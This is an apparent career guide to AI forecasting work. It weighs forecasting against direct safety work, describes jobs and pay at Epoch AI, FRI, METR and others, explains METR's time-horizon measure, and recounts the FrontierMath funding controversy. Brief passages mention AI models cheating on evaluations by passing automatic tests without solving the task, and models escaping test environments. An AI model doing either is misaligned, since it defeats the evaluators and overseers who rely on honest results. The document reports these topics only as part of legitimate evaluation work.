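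The author also argued that returns to forecasting diminish quickly. In the first few hours on a question, a forecaster can read and compare existing arguments. Learning anything new after that takes much longer, while someone looking for a solution may have years of promising work ahead. The author had no model to support the claim, but Vivalt's results suggest that adding people to a single question does bring diminishing returns. The claim is less convincing for the field as a whole, because AI forecasts go out of date quickly.

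The author also doubted that choices between research strategies depend much on when AGI will arrive. A researcher choosing between two ways of making AI safe mainly needs to know which is more likely to work, and can learn more about that by studying the methods than by refining a forecast.

One reader replied that the information could be very valuable to the Future Fund, which might have put almost all its money into AI if it had become convinced that catastrophe was likely. The author agreed that the details of a case like this would probably outweigh the general arguments. Another reader, a forecaster, described forecasting as a way to understand the world better, using probabilities to weed out bad ideas. The forecaster thought estimates of nuclear risk had already affected some decisions, and accepted that direct work matters more if AI is the top priority, but said that people first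 have to find out whether it is.

The author soon became less sure of the original arguments, and wrote of partly disagreeing with "yesterday-me" about how important they were. The list was deliberately one-sided, because the author expected readers to know the case for forecasting already. The author still thought more forecasting is wasteful if someone's estimates already favour direct work and new evidence is unlikely to change that, as with the funder who starts at 10 percent. The author thought the Future Fund might be less settled, in which case it probably should pay for forecasts. FTX collapsed later that year, and the fund lost its money before it could act on what it learned.

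### Which choices turn on dates

The author's doubt about dates is more convincing for researchers than for funders. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) describes several choices that depend on when AI fully automates AI research. Outreach to school and university students is worth much less if that happens in 2027 than in 2035. Supporting candidates for junior political office makes more sense if it happens later, because they need time to reach positions of influence. So does building AI safety research in China, which would take many years and matter more if Chinese companies had caught up by then. Detailed plans for using today's safety techniques are most valuable if the automation happens early.

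Work that prepares for AI to arrive early is often still useful if it arrives later, but Forethought points out that some work for a later arrival has to start now. A funder who prepares only for the earliest plausible date will miss some of that work.

The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, argued in 2025 that people should choose work that would be useful under many AI timelines and spend less time discussing timelines. The leader had seen people give up projects that might have peaked in 2029, spend months looking for quicker ones and end up with worse ones. A person who worked on policy agreed that if governments need to prepare for mass unemployment or an existential threat, having five years or seven makes little difference to the policies.

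Others disagreed because the date affects which US administration will make the most important decisions, whether a student has time to finish a doctorate, and how quickly donors should spend their money. Commenters in another discussion suggested that the size of the gap between two timelines matters less than where it falls. A safety researcher might do much the same work whether AGI is 10 years away or 100. But if there is a serious chance that AI will start improving itself within 18 months, it could be vital to fund engineers to build the best existing safety method into commercial models, which might be a waste of money on a longer timeline.

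Several AI forecasters now think a leading company could hand its research over to AI in 2027. That makes accurate short-range forecasts more useful than they were in 2022, but knowing whether AGI will arrive in 2050 or 2060 is still unlikely to change what many people do.

### How neglected forecasting is

Estimates of annual spending depend on what counts as forecasting. One commenter thought the estimate of $10 million a year from donors focused on AI was too low and put the total closer to $25 million, because funders also pay for forecasting through their other programmes. According to a comment on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund granted $15.9 million in 2025, though not only for AI. The foundation has since closed the fund. Marcus Abramovitch, who wants the grants to stop, still expected the foundation to spend at least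 $5 million a year on forecasting in 2026 and 2027.

The closure makes forecasting more neglected, but it may also mean that the foundation saw better uses for the money. The same commenter welcomed the change because forecasters would presumably now have to meet the same standards as other applicants to each of the foundation's funds.

Headcounts are rougher still. One count from September 2025 found about 600 full-time equivalents working on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. It gives each organisation a label, and adding up some of the labels produces these figures:

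| Kind of work | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Governance | 223 |
| Interpretability (studying how AI models work internally) | 122 |
| Evaluations (testing what models can do and how they behave) | 100 |
| Advocacy | 79 |
| Forecasting | 25 |
| AI control (limiting the harm a model could do if it turned against its users) | 11 |

All 25 forecasters in the count work at Epoch AI. Adding METR, Forethought, the AI Futures Project and AI Impacts, which are listed in the count under other headings, brings the total to 72. The count omits FRI and Metaculus. It also appears to include one organisation twice, and a researcher at another organisation said its figure was far too low. Most of the numbers are estimates based on organisations' websites, so small differences between them mean little.

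Even so, AI forecasting is clearly small. 80,000 Hours thinks each doubling of effort probably produces the same amount of progress. If so, an extra person's contribution is inversely proportional to the number of people already in the field. There are 72 people in forecasting and about 1,040 in everything else, so an extra forecaster would do more good than an extra person elsewhere if doubling the forecasting field would achieve at least 7 percent as much as doubling the rest.

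That test looks easy to pass because it compares a narrow field with a broad one, which is the flaw 80,000 Hours warned about. By the same reasoning, AI control looks more than six times as neglected as forecasting. Someone who can do technical work should compare forecasting with the specific alternatives open to them, several of which may be just as short of people.

Rosenberg accepts that donors should judge FRI against other work on AI. In the comments on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, he argues that they should fund "AI measurement" as its own category alongside governance and technical safety, because it can help people in both fields decide what to do. This is a good argument for having some forecasters but a weaker one for adding more, since the first few can answer the questions that matter most to everyone else.

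### Who should choose forecasting over direct work

Lifland was less enthusiastic in 2024, when he thought that most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants did much less good than its AI safety grants, although he did not count grants such as those to Epoch AI as forecasting. Someone who worked in the forecasting industry replied that funders should concentrate on the best projects in a young field and not judge it by the typical one. A jobseeker can similarly compare the best job they could get in forecasting with the best they could get in direct work.

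Suppose the extra forecaster in the funder example could instead join project B and make it 1 percent more valuable. That would add about 0.07 units, or three times as much as forecasting for a single funder, so the person should choose forecasting only if the forecast would help at least four such funders. Someone who could make B 5 percent more valuable should choose forecasting only if it would help at least 16.

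People experienced in technical safety research or policy will therefore usually do more good by staying in that work, especially if AI may arrive soon, because Forethought expects skilled people to be scarcer than money in that case. Skill at forecasting is not a strong reason for them to switch. Lifland guessed that 30 to 60 percent of full-time AI safety staff, or more than 300 people based on the 2025 count, could become superforecasters if they put in the time.

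Forecasting is a better choice for people who offer something the existing forecasters lack and would be only average at direct work. Examples might include a statistician who can tell whether an AI trend has broken, or a former official whom ministers trust. An economist who can collect good data on how companies use AI could improve the forecasts of everyone who uses the data. The case is much weaker for someone whose main strength is giving well-calibrated answers to questions that other people have written, because they can keep doing that in the evenings while working on something else.

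## Choosing a kind of work

Few full-time jobs in AI forecasting consist mainly of making forecasts. Employers mostly pay people to collect data, write questions, test AI models or advise clients. Someone whose main skill is calibrated judgment therefore has fewer jobs to choose from than someone who can also analyse data, write software or run a study.

Epoch AI and METR both had open positions in November 2026. FRI advertised for analysts in the spring, and the AI Futures Project was looking for a policy researcher in June. Forethought closed a hiring round in November 2025 and was still collecting expressions of interest in 2026. The 80,000 Hours review of forecasting careers also recommends AI Impacts, Metaculus and Good Judgment, but it first appeared in 2021, so a jobseeker should check whether those three are still hiring.

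### Trend and data research

Epoch AI's trend researchers produce public datasets, short written findings and longer reports. Its current advertisement, *Researcher / Senior Researcher*, covers six teams. The data centre team studies how much AI infrastructure companies are building and what might hold them back. The supply chain team tries to find out where the world's AI chips are, who is using them and how the users pay for them. The impacts team designs polls and experiments on how people use AI, and another team maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index and studies breaks in its trend. A fifth team reviews other people's benchmarks. The sixth builds new ones, but Epoch AI has paused hiring for it until the end of 2026.

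A typical project estimates a quantity that nobody publishes. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many AI chips a new data centre holds, and a planning document gives its power supply as 300 megawatts. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the site has enough power for about 200,000 chips. The researcher then has to work out how far off the 1.5 kilowatt figure could be. At 1.2 kilowatts the answer is 250,000 chips, and at 2 kilowatts it is 150,000. The published estimate should include that range, and the researcher would look for a second source, such as the owner's chip purchases, to narrow it.

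In *Researcher*, a job advertisement from earlier in 2026, Epoch AI asked all applicants for strong coding skills. It also asked data researchers for experience with regression and bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling a dataset to see how much a result could vary by chance), and welcomed people who had worked on chip design, satellite images, surveys or investment research. The newer advertisement drops coding from the general list, which now consists mainly of learning quickly, reasoning well under uncertainty, following AI trends and communicating clearly, but each team still has its own preferences.

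Epoch AI has also raised its advertised pay, from $100,000 to $160,000 up to $115,000 to $185,000 for researchers, and from $150,000 to $250,000 up to $168,000 to $300,000 for senior researchers. At least one job board still shows the old range above the new text, so the employer's own figures are more reliable. The jobs are remote, and Epoch AI hires in many countries between the Pacific and Central European time zones.

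This work suits people who enjoy making estimates from little evidence and don't mind changing subjects often. An applicant who already knows one part of the industry well, such as electricity supply, can contribute knowledge that a good generalist would need months to learn.

### Expert panels and question platforms

Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) design the studies, and other people make most of the forecasts. Research analysts do background reading, help design surveys, write questions and draft the results, according to FRI's *Research Analyst and Senior Research Analyst*. The more statistical job described in FRI's *Data Analyst and Senior Data Analyst* involves managing and analysing data and helping to design experiments.

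Writing a question is harder than it looks. Suppose an expert says in an interview that they would worry more if AI systems began doing research on their own. Nobody could score a forecast of that, so the analyst has to pick an observable event, such as whether, before 2029, a particular journal will publish a paper whose human authors state that an AI system chose the problem and did the work. The analyst also has to decide how to score the question if the journal closes or the authors later disagree about who did what.

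Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised a remote research analyst job in 2026 at $70,000 to $130,000. The listing doesn't name the employer, but the title and duties match those of a job at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). FRI hires part-time research assistants, who work ten or more hours a week reviewing literature, collecting historical data and answering forecasters' questions during tournaments. FRI's *Content Editor* listing offered contractors $20 an hour to summarise forecasters' reasoning and turn experts' suggestions into questions. That would come to about $40,000 a year full-time, so few people could make a career of it.

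The junior jobs have broad requirements. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Research Assistant*, a copy of an FRI advertisement, lists general research skills, clear writing, an interest in quantitative forecasting and the ability to work alone. The analyst jobs suit social scientists and anyone who enjoys finding the ambiguity in a question more than getting the answer right.

Platforms such as Metaculus need analysts too. Metaculus' *Research Analyst AI Forecasting* role, which dates from January 2025 or earlier, was for someone in London or New York. The analyst would combine their own research with the views of experts and the site's forecasters. The work included public reports meant to interest AI researchers and policymakers, and confidential reports for organisations with a decision to make. Good Judgment sells the forecasts themselves. But most people who forecast on these sites do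 it in their spare time.

### Scenarios and models of AI progress

Researchers at the AI Futures Project and Forethought try to work out what could happen when no past trend is a good guide. They publish stories, essays and mathematical models. In a typical project, a researcher might ask how much faster AI research would go if AI did all the coding. The researcher breaks the question into parts, estimates each from whatever data exist, builds a model, checks which inputs change the answer most, and sends a draft to people likely to disagree. The AI Futures Project has also developed a tabletop exercise in which players act out the development of AGI. Researchers elsewhere sometimes do similar work. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), a staff member there published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model.

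The AI Futures Project has at most ten staff, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI Futures Project*. In June 2026 the project offered $150,000 to $200,000 for a policy researcher with five to nine years of experience, and $120,000 to $200,000 to people who sent a general expression of interest. An organisation this small hires so rarely that preparing only for a job there is unwise.

Forethought gives researchers unusual freedom. In *(Senior) Research Fellow*, the listing for a hiring round that closed in November 2025, Forethought looked for senior fellows who could choose and lead their own projects with little guidance, because often nobody else has thought more deeply about the subject. They needed a strong record of original research. Research fellows could be new to the field, and would start by working with senior colleagues while spending 20 to 50 percent of their time exploring their own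 ideas. In Britain, senior fellows were offered £130,000 to £150,000 and research fellows £80,000 to £105,000, with slightly higher pay in Berkeley. Academics on sabbatical could apply to visit for 3 to 12 months.

The freedom is risky for some people. A trend researcher may learn within months that an estimate is wrong, when a company publishes the real number, but a researcher who models an intelligence explosion could spend years on a mistaken assumption. The job suits people who have already finished a long project without close supervision and who ask for criticism before anyone offers it.

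### Measuring what AI models can do

METR's researchers run experiments on AI models and publish the results, which other forecasters extrapolate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how they evaluate a new model. They first connect it to software that lets it use tools and try it on a small set of practice tasks. They then give it each main task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. Next they look for cheating, such as passing the automatic test without solving the problem. Programs flag suspicious runs and several people review them. The process takes at least one or two weeks, partly because the equipment breaks and some tasks turn out to have faults.

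The work is more like software engineering than judgmental forecasting. In its job listings, METR (2026) says it mainly wants people to run and improve its evaluations, with experience in machine learning research and in building reliable software. An older METR advertisement, *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, sets a lower minimum, the ability to write a quick data analysis in Python. Applicants should also expect to read a lot of transcripts of what AI agents did.

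The salary at METR is $285,548 to $503,116, which starts close to the top of Epoch AI's senior range. METR sets its pay to compete with the leading AI companies, and its technical staff work three to five days a week from its office in Berkeley, where living is expensive. High pay attracts strong applicants, so the person METR hires may be easier to replace.

Epoch AI's *Researcher, Evaluations* role is a version of this job for people less interested in programming. Epoch wanted someone to collect realistic office tasks, write the rules for grading them and test each new model on them. Such tasks rarely have a single right answer, so much of the skill is in deciding what counts as good work.

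### How METR's time horizon works

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) bases on how long a task takes a skilled person. That scale has no upper limit. A benchmark score can't rise above 100 percent, so a forecaster can't extend the trend for long, and ten points on one test mean something different from ten points on another.

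They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person a second or so, and the longest took 30 hours. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia took one minute, for example, and making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster took eight hours. A computer could score every answer.

The researchers then paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks, and timed them. The attempts, about 800 of them, took 2,529 hours in total. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

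Next they gave the same tasks to AI models, about eight times each, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and σ is 0.5. The time horizon is therefore the task length at which the fitted curve gives the model a 50 percent chance of success.

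OpenAI's o3, for example, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. If β is 0.86, using natural logarithms, the curve gives o3 an 80 percent chance of completing a 22-minute task and a 20 percent chance of completing one that takes a little over nine hours. This β is illustrative, but it fits the finding that horizons at 80 percent success were four to six times shorter than at 50 percent.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not, as people often assume, how long the model can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and was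 inconsistent on the rest.

Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date. The horizon had grown from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, doubling about every 207 days. A forecaster can use this trend to estimate when models will manage a month of work, or 167 hours. Growing from 110 minutes to 167 hours takes about 6.5 doublings, or 3.7 years at 207 days each, which gives a date near the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031.

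Because growth is steady and exponential, measurement errors have surprisingly little effect on this forecast. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, models would need another 3.3 doublings, and the forecast date would be less than two years later. A change in the doubling time matters more, because its effect builds up with every doubling.

On the original trend, models would have reached a horizon of 40 hours in about October 2027. METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The original forecast was therefore about a year too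 slow, although Kwa and colleagues had noticed that progress might already be speeding up.

### What can go wrong with the time horizon

Independent analysts trust the growth rate more than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to include the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But METR ignores people's failed attempts, and about half of the attempts at the longer tasks in the original study had failed. Accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR's staff also fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

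METR assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), using the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Someone who extrapolates from a period when models were progressing through the 2-to-30-minute range will expect too much progress afterwards.

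Long tasks are also expensive to measure. If METR wanted three people to finish a 200-hour task at $100 an hour, timing it would cost $60,000, not counting anyone who gave up. By May 2026, METR was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. The November update added much longer ones, but some of their lengths were estimates. It also becomes unclear what counts as a long task. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports a colleague's suggestion that the time a large team would need might reflect difficulty better than the time one person would need, since many AI agents can share a big job.

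The measure also covers only part of what people do at work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need no background knowledge, so its two-hour tasks are what a new freelancer could do in two hours. On some of METR's own software repairs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The November update included work that requires judgment, and the models did worse. For instance, METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

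*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside the companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of that gap could be due to the companies' tasks being messier, and METR expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. The more serious finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, forecasters who use METR's trend to predict when real research will be automated will be too early, but four months of data from one company isn't enough to tell whether it will.

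These disputes show where a new researcher could help. METR and its critics more or less agree on how to fit a curve, but they lack a good supply of long, realistic tasks with reliable data on how long people take to do them. They also lack a way to grade work that has no answer key. People who have managed large projects in software or science may be better at providing both than people who have studied forecasting.

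### Forecasting for a particular decision-maker

Applied forecasters produce analysis to help someone make a particular decision. The Swift Centre sells this as a service, and Epoch AI has a consultations team. Epoch AI's job advertisement *Researcher, Consultations*, from October 2025, describes clients who send questions by Slack and get an answer within a day. After a major model release, the team briefs clients on whether the model is ahead of the trend. It also writes long reports on subjects such as AI's demand for electricity, and takes hour-long calls. One example question in the advertisement is whether to believe the reported cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose low price surprised investors.

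Epoch AI wanted people who could code well, write clearly, make quick estimates and handle several clients at once, and who had done research on at least one part of the AI industry. It offered about $100,000, or more for very relevant experience. That was a year before its latest pay rise, so a similar job would probably pay more now.

AI companies employ people for related work. The Opportunities Board has advertised a job at Google DeepMind for a scientist to model risks under the company's safety framework, and one at Anthropic for an economist in London. Such staff can see unreleased models and may attend the meetings where the company makes decisions. They also have less freedom to publish, which makes their work harder for outsiders to check and for future employers to judge. In government, a forecaster's job title may not include the word "forecaster".

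Before they start work, applied forecasters can ask what the client would do if the forecast probability were 20 percent, and what they would do if it were 60 percent. The job suits people who can give a useful answer within a day and deliver bad news tactfully. It will frustrate anyone who wants months to get a number right, or who would mind a manager ignoring it.

### Engineering, design, communications and operations

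Forecasting organisations also need people who don't make forecasts. Epoch AI's *Join us in understanding the path of AI* lists openings for a software engineer to build cybersecurity benchmarks, a head of design and a producer of short videos for TikTok and Instagram. The engineer would also have to stop an AI model from escaping the test environment. In mid-2026, Epoch AI offered $125,000 to $200,000 for a different benchmarking engineer job. The Opportunities Board listed that job with an AI-generated description of research on AI's effects on society, which is another reason to read the employer's own advertisement.

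METR pays engineers much more. It offered $285,548 to $428,581 for an engineer with at least eight years' experience to run its cloud computing systems, which may have many thousands of test environments open at once. *METR*, a job-site profile, lists $153,000 to $215,000 for an IT systems engineer and $492,000 to $578,000 for a chief information security officer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Strategy Fellow* position, by contrast, was open to generalists early in their careers, who would look for funding, help with grant applications and track the institute's goals.

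The value of these jobs depends on how much they help everyone else. An engineer who makes 20 researchers 5 percent more productive adds about as much as another researcher would. A designer who helps a minister's adviser understand a chart could do more good than that, or none if the chart bears on no decision. These jobs suit people who are already good at their profession but would be only average researchers.

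### Three careers

*Forecasting and related research and implementation* (Todd, 2021) gives two examples of people in this career: Danny Hernandez, and Julia Galef, a writer and podcaster on clear thinking. In 2018, while at OpenAI, Hernandez published "AI and Compute" with Dario Amodei. They found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Hernandez then measured how quickly better algorithms were reducing the computing power needed for a given result, and later moved to Anthropic, which Amodei had co-founded. The 3.4-month trend did not last, but other researchers, including the founders of Epoch AI, later collected better data on the computing power used in training.

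Ajeya Cotra started at Open Philanthropy, a funder, where she wrote a long report in 2020 estimating when transformative AI might arrive. She based the estimate on a comparison between the computing power needed to train such a system and that of the human brain. The funder could use the report when deciding on grants, and published it so that others could challenge its assumptions. Cotra now works at METR, where researchers collect the kind of evidence such forecasts need. Kwa and colleagues, who measured the time horizon, list her among the people who had discussed similar ideas earlier.

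Eli Lifland began in competitive forecasting on Metaculus and wrote publicly about its limits. He later helped write *AI 2027* and now works on the AI Futures Project's timelines. His contest record gave readers reason to take his judgment seriously, but he became influential by building models and explaining them.

All three used more than one method and published work that strangers could criticise. They also started when very few people worked on AI forecasting, and many others with similar plans never became well known. Their careers are therefore better evidence of which skills transfer between these jobs than of how likely a newcomer is to succeed.

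### Comparing the jobs

The choice partly depends on which step of the argument for forecasting seems weakest. Someone who doubts that AI forecasts are accurate enough could collect better data or measure models, while someone who thinks good forecasts go unused could look at applied work. The pay figures are from 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| Kind of work | Main output | Skills employers want | Advertised pay | Whom it suits |
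|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend and data research (Epoch AI) | Datasets, charts, reports | Estimation, statistics, clear writing | $115,000–185,000; senior $168,000–300,000 | Curious generalists; people who know one part of the AI industry |
| Expert panels and question platforms (FRI, Metaculus) | Surveys, tournaments, questions | Study design, precise writing, data analysis | $70,000–130,000 for a research analyst | Social scientists and careful writers |
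| Scenarios and models (AI Futures Project, Forethought) | Scenarios, essays, mathematical models | Original research, independence, quantitative reasoning | $150,000–200,000 for a policy researcher; £80,000–150,000 at Forethought (2025) | People who can work for months with little guidance |
| Capability measurement (METR) | Tests of AI models, time horizons | Software engineering, experience of machine learning research | $285,548–503,116 | Engineers and experimental researchers |
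| Applied forecasting (Swift Centre, Epoch AI's consultations team, AI companies) | Briefings and advice for one client | Fast estimation, industry knowledge, tact | About $100,000 at Epoch AI (2025) | People who work quickly and want to be close to decisions |
| Engineering, design, communications and operations | Software, charts, videos, working systems | Professional skill in the field concerned | $125,000–200,000 for an Epoch AI engineer; $153,000–578,000 at METR | Skilled professionals who would be average researchers |

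## Judging an employer: its funding, its independence and the harm its work could do

Two organisations can advertise almost the same research job but offer very different chances of doing good. One may run out of money within a year, or take on clients that make readers doubt its results. Its staff may also help AI companies move faster, which someone worried about AI risk would not want. A candidate can check for most of these problems in public documents.

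Several of the examples below concern Epoch AI, partly because it has published so much about its funders, clients and mistakes. An employer that has published less about itself isn't necessarily safer.

### How long the money will last

On 30 March 2026, Coefficient Giving made its Forecasting Fund inactive, a year after the fund's reported $15.9 million of grants.

The timing was worst for people who had just applied for money. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* had offered $8 million to $10 million in total for AI tools that make forecasts or help people reason well, with typical grants expected to be $100,000 to $1 million and to last six months to two years. Applications closed on 6 February. On 25 February, the foundation announced that it was winding down the fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned. Someone who had turned down another job to work on one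 of these projects would have learned this less than three weeks after the deadline.

The foundation still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. According to Epoch AI's *Our funding*, the foundation gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026, its largest grant to the organisation so far. So a fund's closure does not always threaten an employer, and is less likely to if the employer's work clearly concerns AI.

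The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which wrote software for forecasters, has no full-time employees left, its founder reports in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*. It had mostly asked funders for much less than $1 million at a time, but still struggled to raise money. The founder says that two interested funders, the FTX Future Fund and the Forecasting Fund, "both closed fairly quickly". The founder also felt short of computing power and worried that AI would advance soon, and left to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. QURI has enough money to keep its main software running for at least four years, but not to develop anything new.

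An employer that depends on one funder is a riskier place to work than the size of its budget suggests. Suppose two institutes each raise and spend $200,000 a month and have $2 million in the bank. One gets 90 percent of its income from a single foundation. If that foundation withdraws, the institute has to draw $180,000 a month from its savings, which will last about 11 months. The other has five equal funders. If one withdraws, it has to draw only $40,000 a month, and its savings will last more than four years.

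Epoch AI is closer to the first institute. The donations it lists with stated amounts total about $50 million, and about 96 percent of that came from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch AI's total income is lower, because Epoch AI also earns money from clients and leaves donations below $70,000 off the list. The type of grant matters too. An employer can spend general support on any salary, but Coefficient Giving gave $2.7 million specifically for Epoch AI's data centre tracker. A researcher hired for the tracker may want to ask what would happen to the job when that grant ends.

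Coefficient Giving funds several employers in the field, so moving to another one may not protect a forecaster much if the foundation stops funding forecasting. Forecasters who lost their jobs would be competing with colleagues for places at organisations that had just lost the same funder. Coefficient Giving is also the largest donor to 80,000 Hours, which recommends the career, so advice from 80,000 Hours is not independent evidence that the funding will last.

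EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of effective altruist donors, is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund that lists forecasting among the fields it will support. The new fund starts with only about $1 million, and EA Funds expects most grants to be below $150,000. A grant of that size might pay one researcher for a year or test an idea for a new organisation, but the fund won't replace a large foundation.

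Much larger sums may come from people who work at AI companies. One of the old fund's managers writes in *Closing the LTFF* that other funders are working out how to spend billions of dollars from these donors. This money would make forecasters less dependent on one foundation, but people whose wealth depends on AI companies could then be paying the salaries of those who judge how dangerous the companies' models are.

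### FrontierMath and who owned the answers

Epoch AI damaged its reputation for independence in 2024 with its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. When it announced the benchmark in November, the best AI models solved fewer than 2 percent of the problems, which were new and unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent. The same day, Epoch AI added thanks to OpenAI for supporting the benchmark to its paper.

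OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, as Fortune (2025) reported after one of Epoch AI's contractors complained in public. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the contractor wrote that many of the mathematicians who supplied problems had not known this. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to email each other about the problems or use shared online editors. Many people therefore assumed that no AI company would see the answers. The contractor believed that even some of the paper's named authors had not known about OpenAI's funding.

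Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in the comments. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funder until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but not which one. OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, but had agreed verbally not to train models on them.

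The fuller account in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* makes Epoch AI look worse in one respect. The contract required Epoch AI to get permission before naming OpenAI in public, but Epoch AI had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and it did not tell all of them.

According to the same account, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can see all the problems and the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI was holding back those 50 solutions so that it could test models independently. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said the team was still developing this private set, although Besiroglu's apology had given the impression that it already existed.

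Access to the answers can distort a score even if the company never trains on them. Suppose a company tries 50 small changes to a model, tests each version on the benchmark and keeps the changes that raise the score. The final model will score well partly because the company chose changes that suited those problems. If Epoch AI had kept the answers and graded only finished models, the company would have learned much less from each test. OpenAI's staff denied using the problems to guide the development of o3, and Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine. But Epoch AI could not vouch for it until the private set was ready.

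Epoch AI later promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access to them, and tell every contributor who is paying. It now publicly lists its work for OpenAI, including two FrontierMath projects in 2026. The promise to contributors matters most for a candidate, because a junior researcher whose name is on a paper shares the blame if readers later discover an undisclosed sponsor, even if the researcher didn't know about the sponsor.

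### Working for companies, investors and governments

Epoch AI's consulting work raises similar questions about independence. *Work with our experts* lists the EU AI Office and two investment firms, Bridgewater and Sequoia Capital, among Epoch AI's current and former clients. Epoch AI has also tested models for Google DeepMind and xAI.

Epoch AI says it takes on clients because they subsidise its public research, tell it which questions are urgent and give it useful criticism. It prefers projects it can publish and clients who make important decisions about AI. It tries to charge at least as much as commercial consultants, so that donors do not subsidise an investment firm. It also asks for full editorial control over anything it can publish.

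That last condition protects the public reports but not work that stays private. A regulator may use the answer to a confidential question to write a safer rule, while an investor who asks how fast AI revenue will grow may simply make a better trade. Both clients' fees pay for public research, but only the regulator's project is likely to reduce risk directly. A candidate for a consulting job can ask how Epoch AI divided last year's consulting hours between the two kinds of client, and how much of the work it published.

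FRI faces similar questions. One commenter on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* says that AI companies pay FRI for forecasts to use in their safety planning, and takes this as a sign that the forecasts are useful. The payments may be such a sign, but they also give FRI a reason to avoid annoying the companies. Much of this work is confidential, so outsiders can't check whether FRI acts on that reason.

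Epoch AI also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor companies, because the shares should rise if AI advances quickly, which is when it thinks its work will matter most. This is a sensible hedge for a charity. But Epoch AI publishes estimates of chip supply and company revenue that could affect share prices, so a new employee should ask who is allowed to trade shares before a report comes out.

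### Mechanize and the people who left

In 2025, Besiroglu left Epoch AI to start Mechanize with his colleague Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had recently left Epoch. The company began with software engineering. Its long-term goal is "the full automation of valuable work across the economy", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026).

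Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI agents practise. An agent attempts a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and an automatic grader scores the result. The developer then trains the model to repeat whatever earned a high score. Epoch AI's staff need many of the same skills to build a benchmark, since they also must invent realistic tasks and decide how to score them. The main difference is whether a developer uses the score to measure a model or to improve it.

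Critics felt that money meant to make AI safer had helped to train people who were now speeding up its development. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, told Besiroglu "You are a traitor". Jeroen W, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, feared a repeat of Anthropic, whose founders also had ties to effective altruism. Jeroen W thought Anthropic had made AI more capable instead of protecting people from it.

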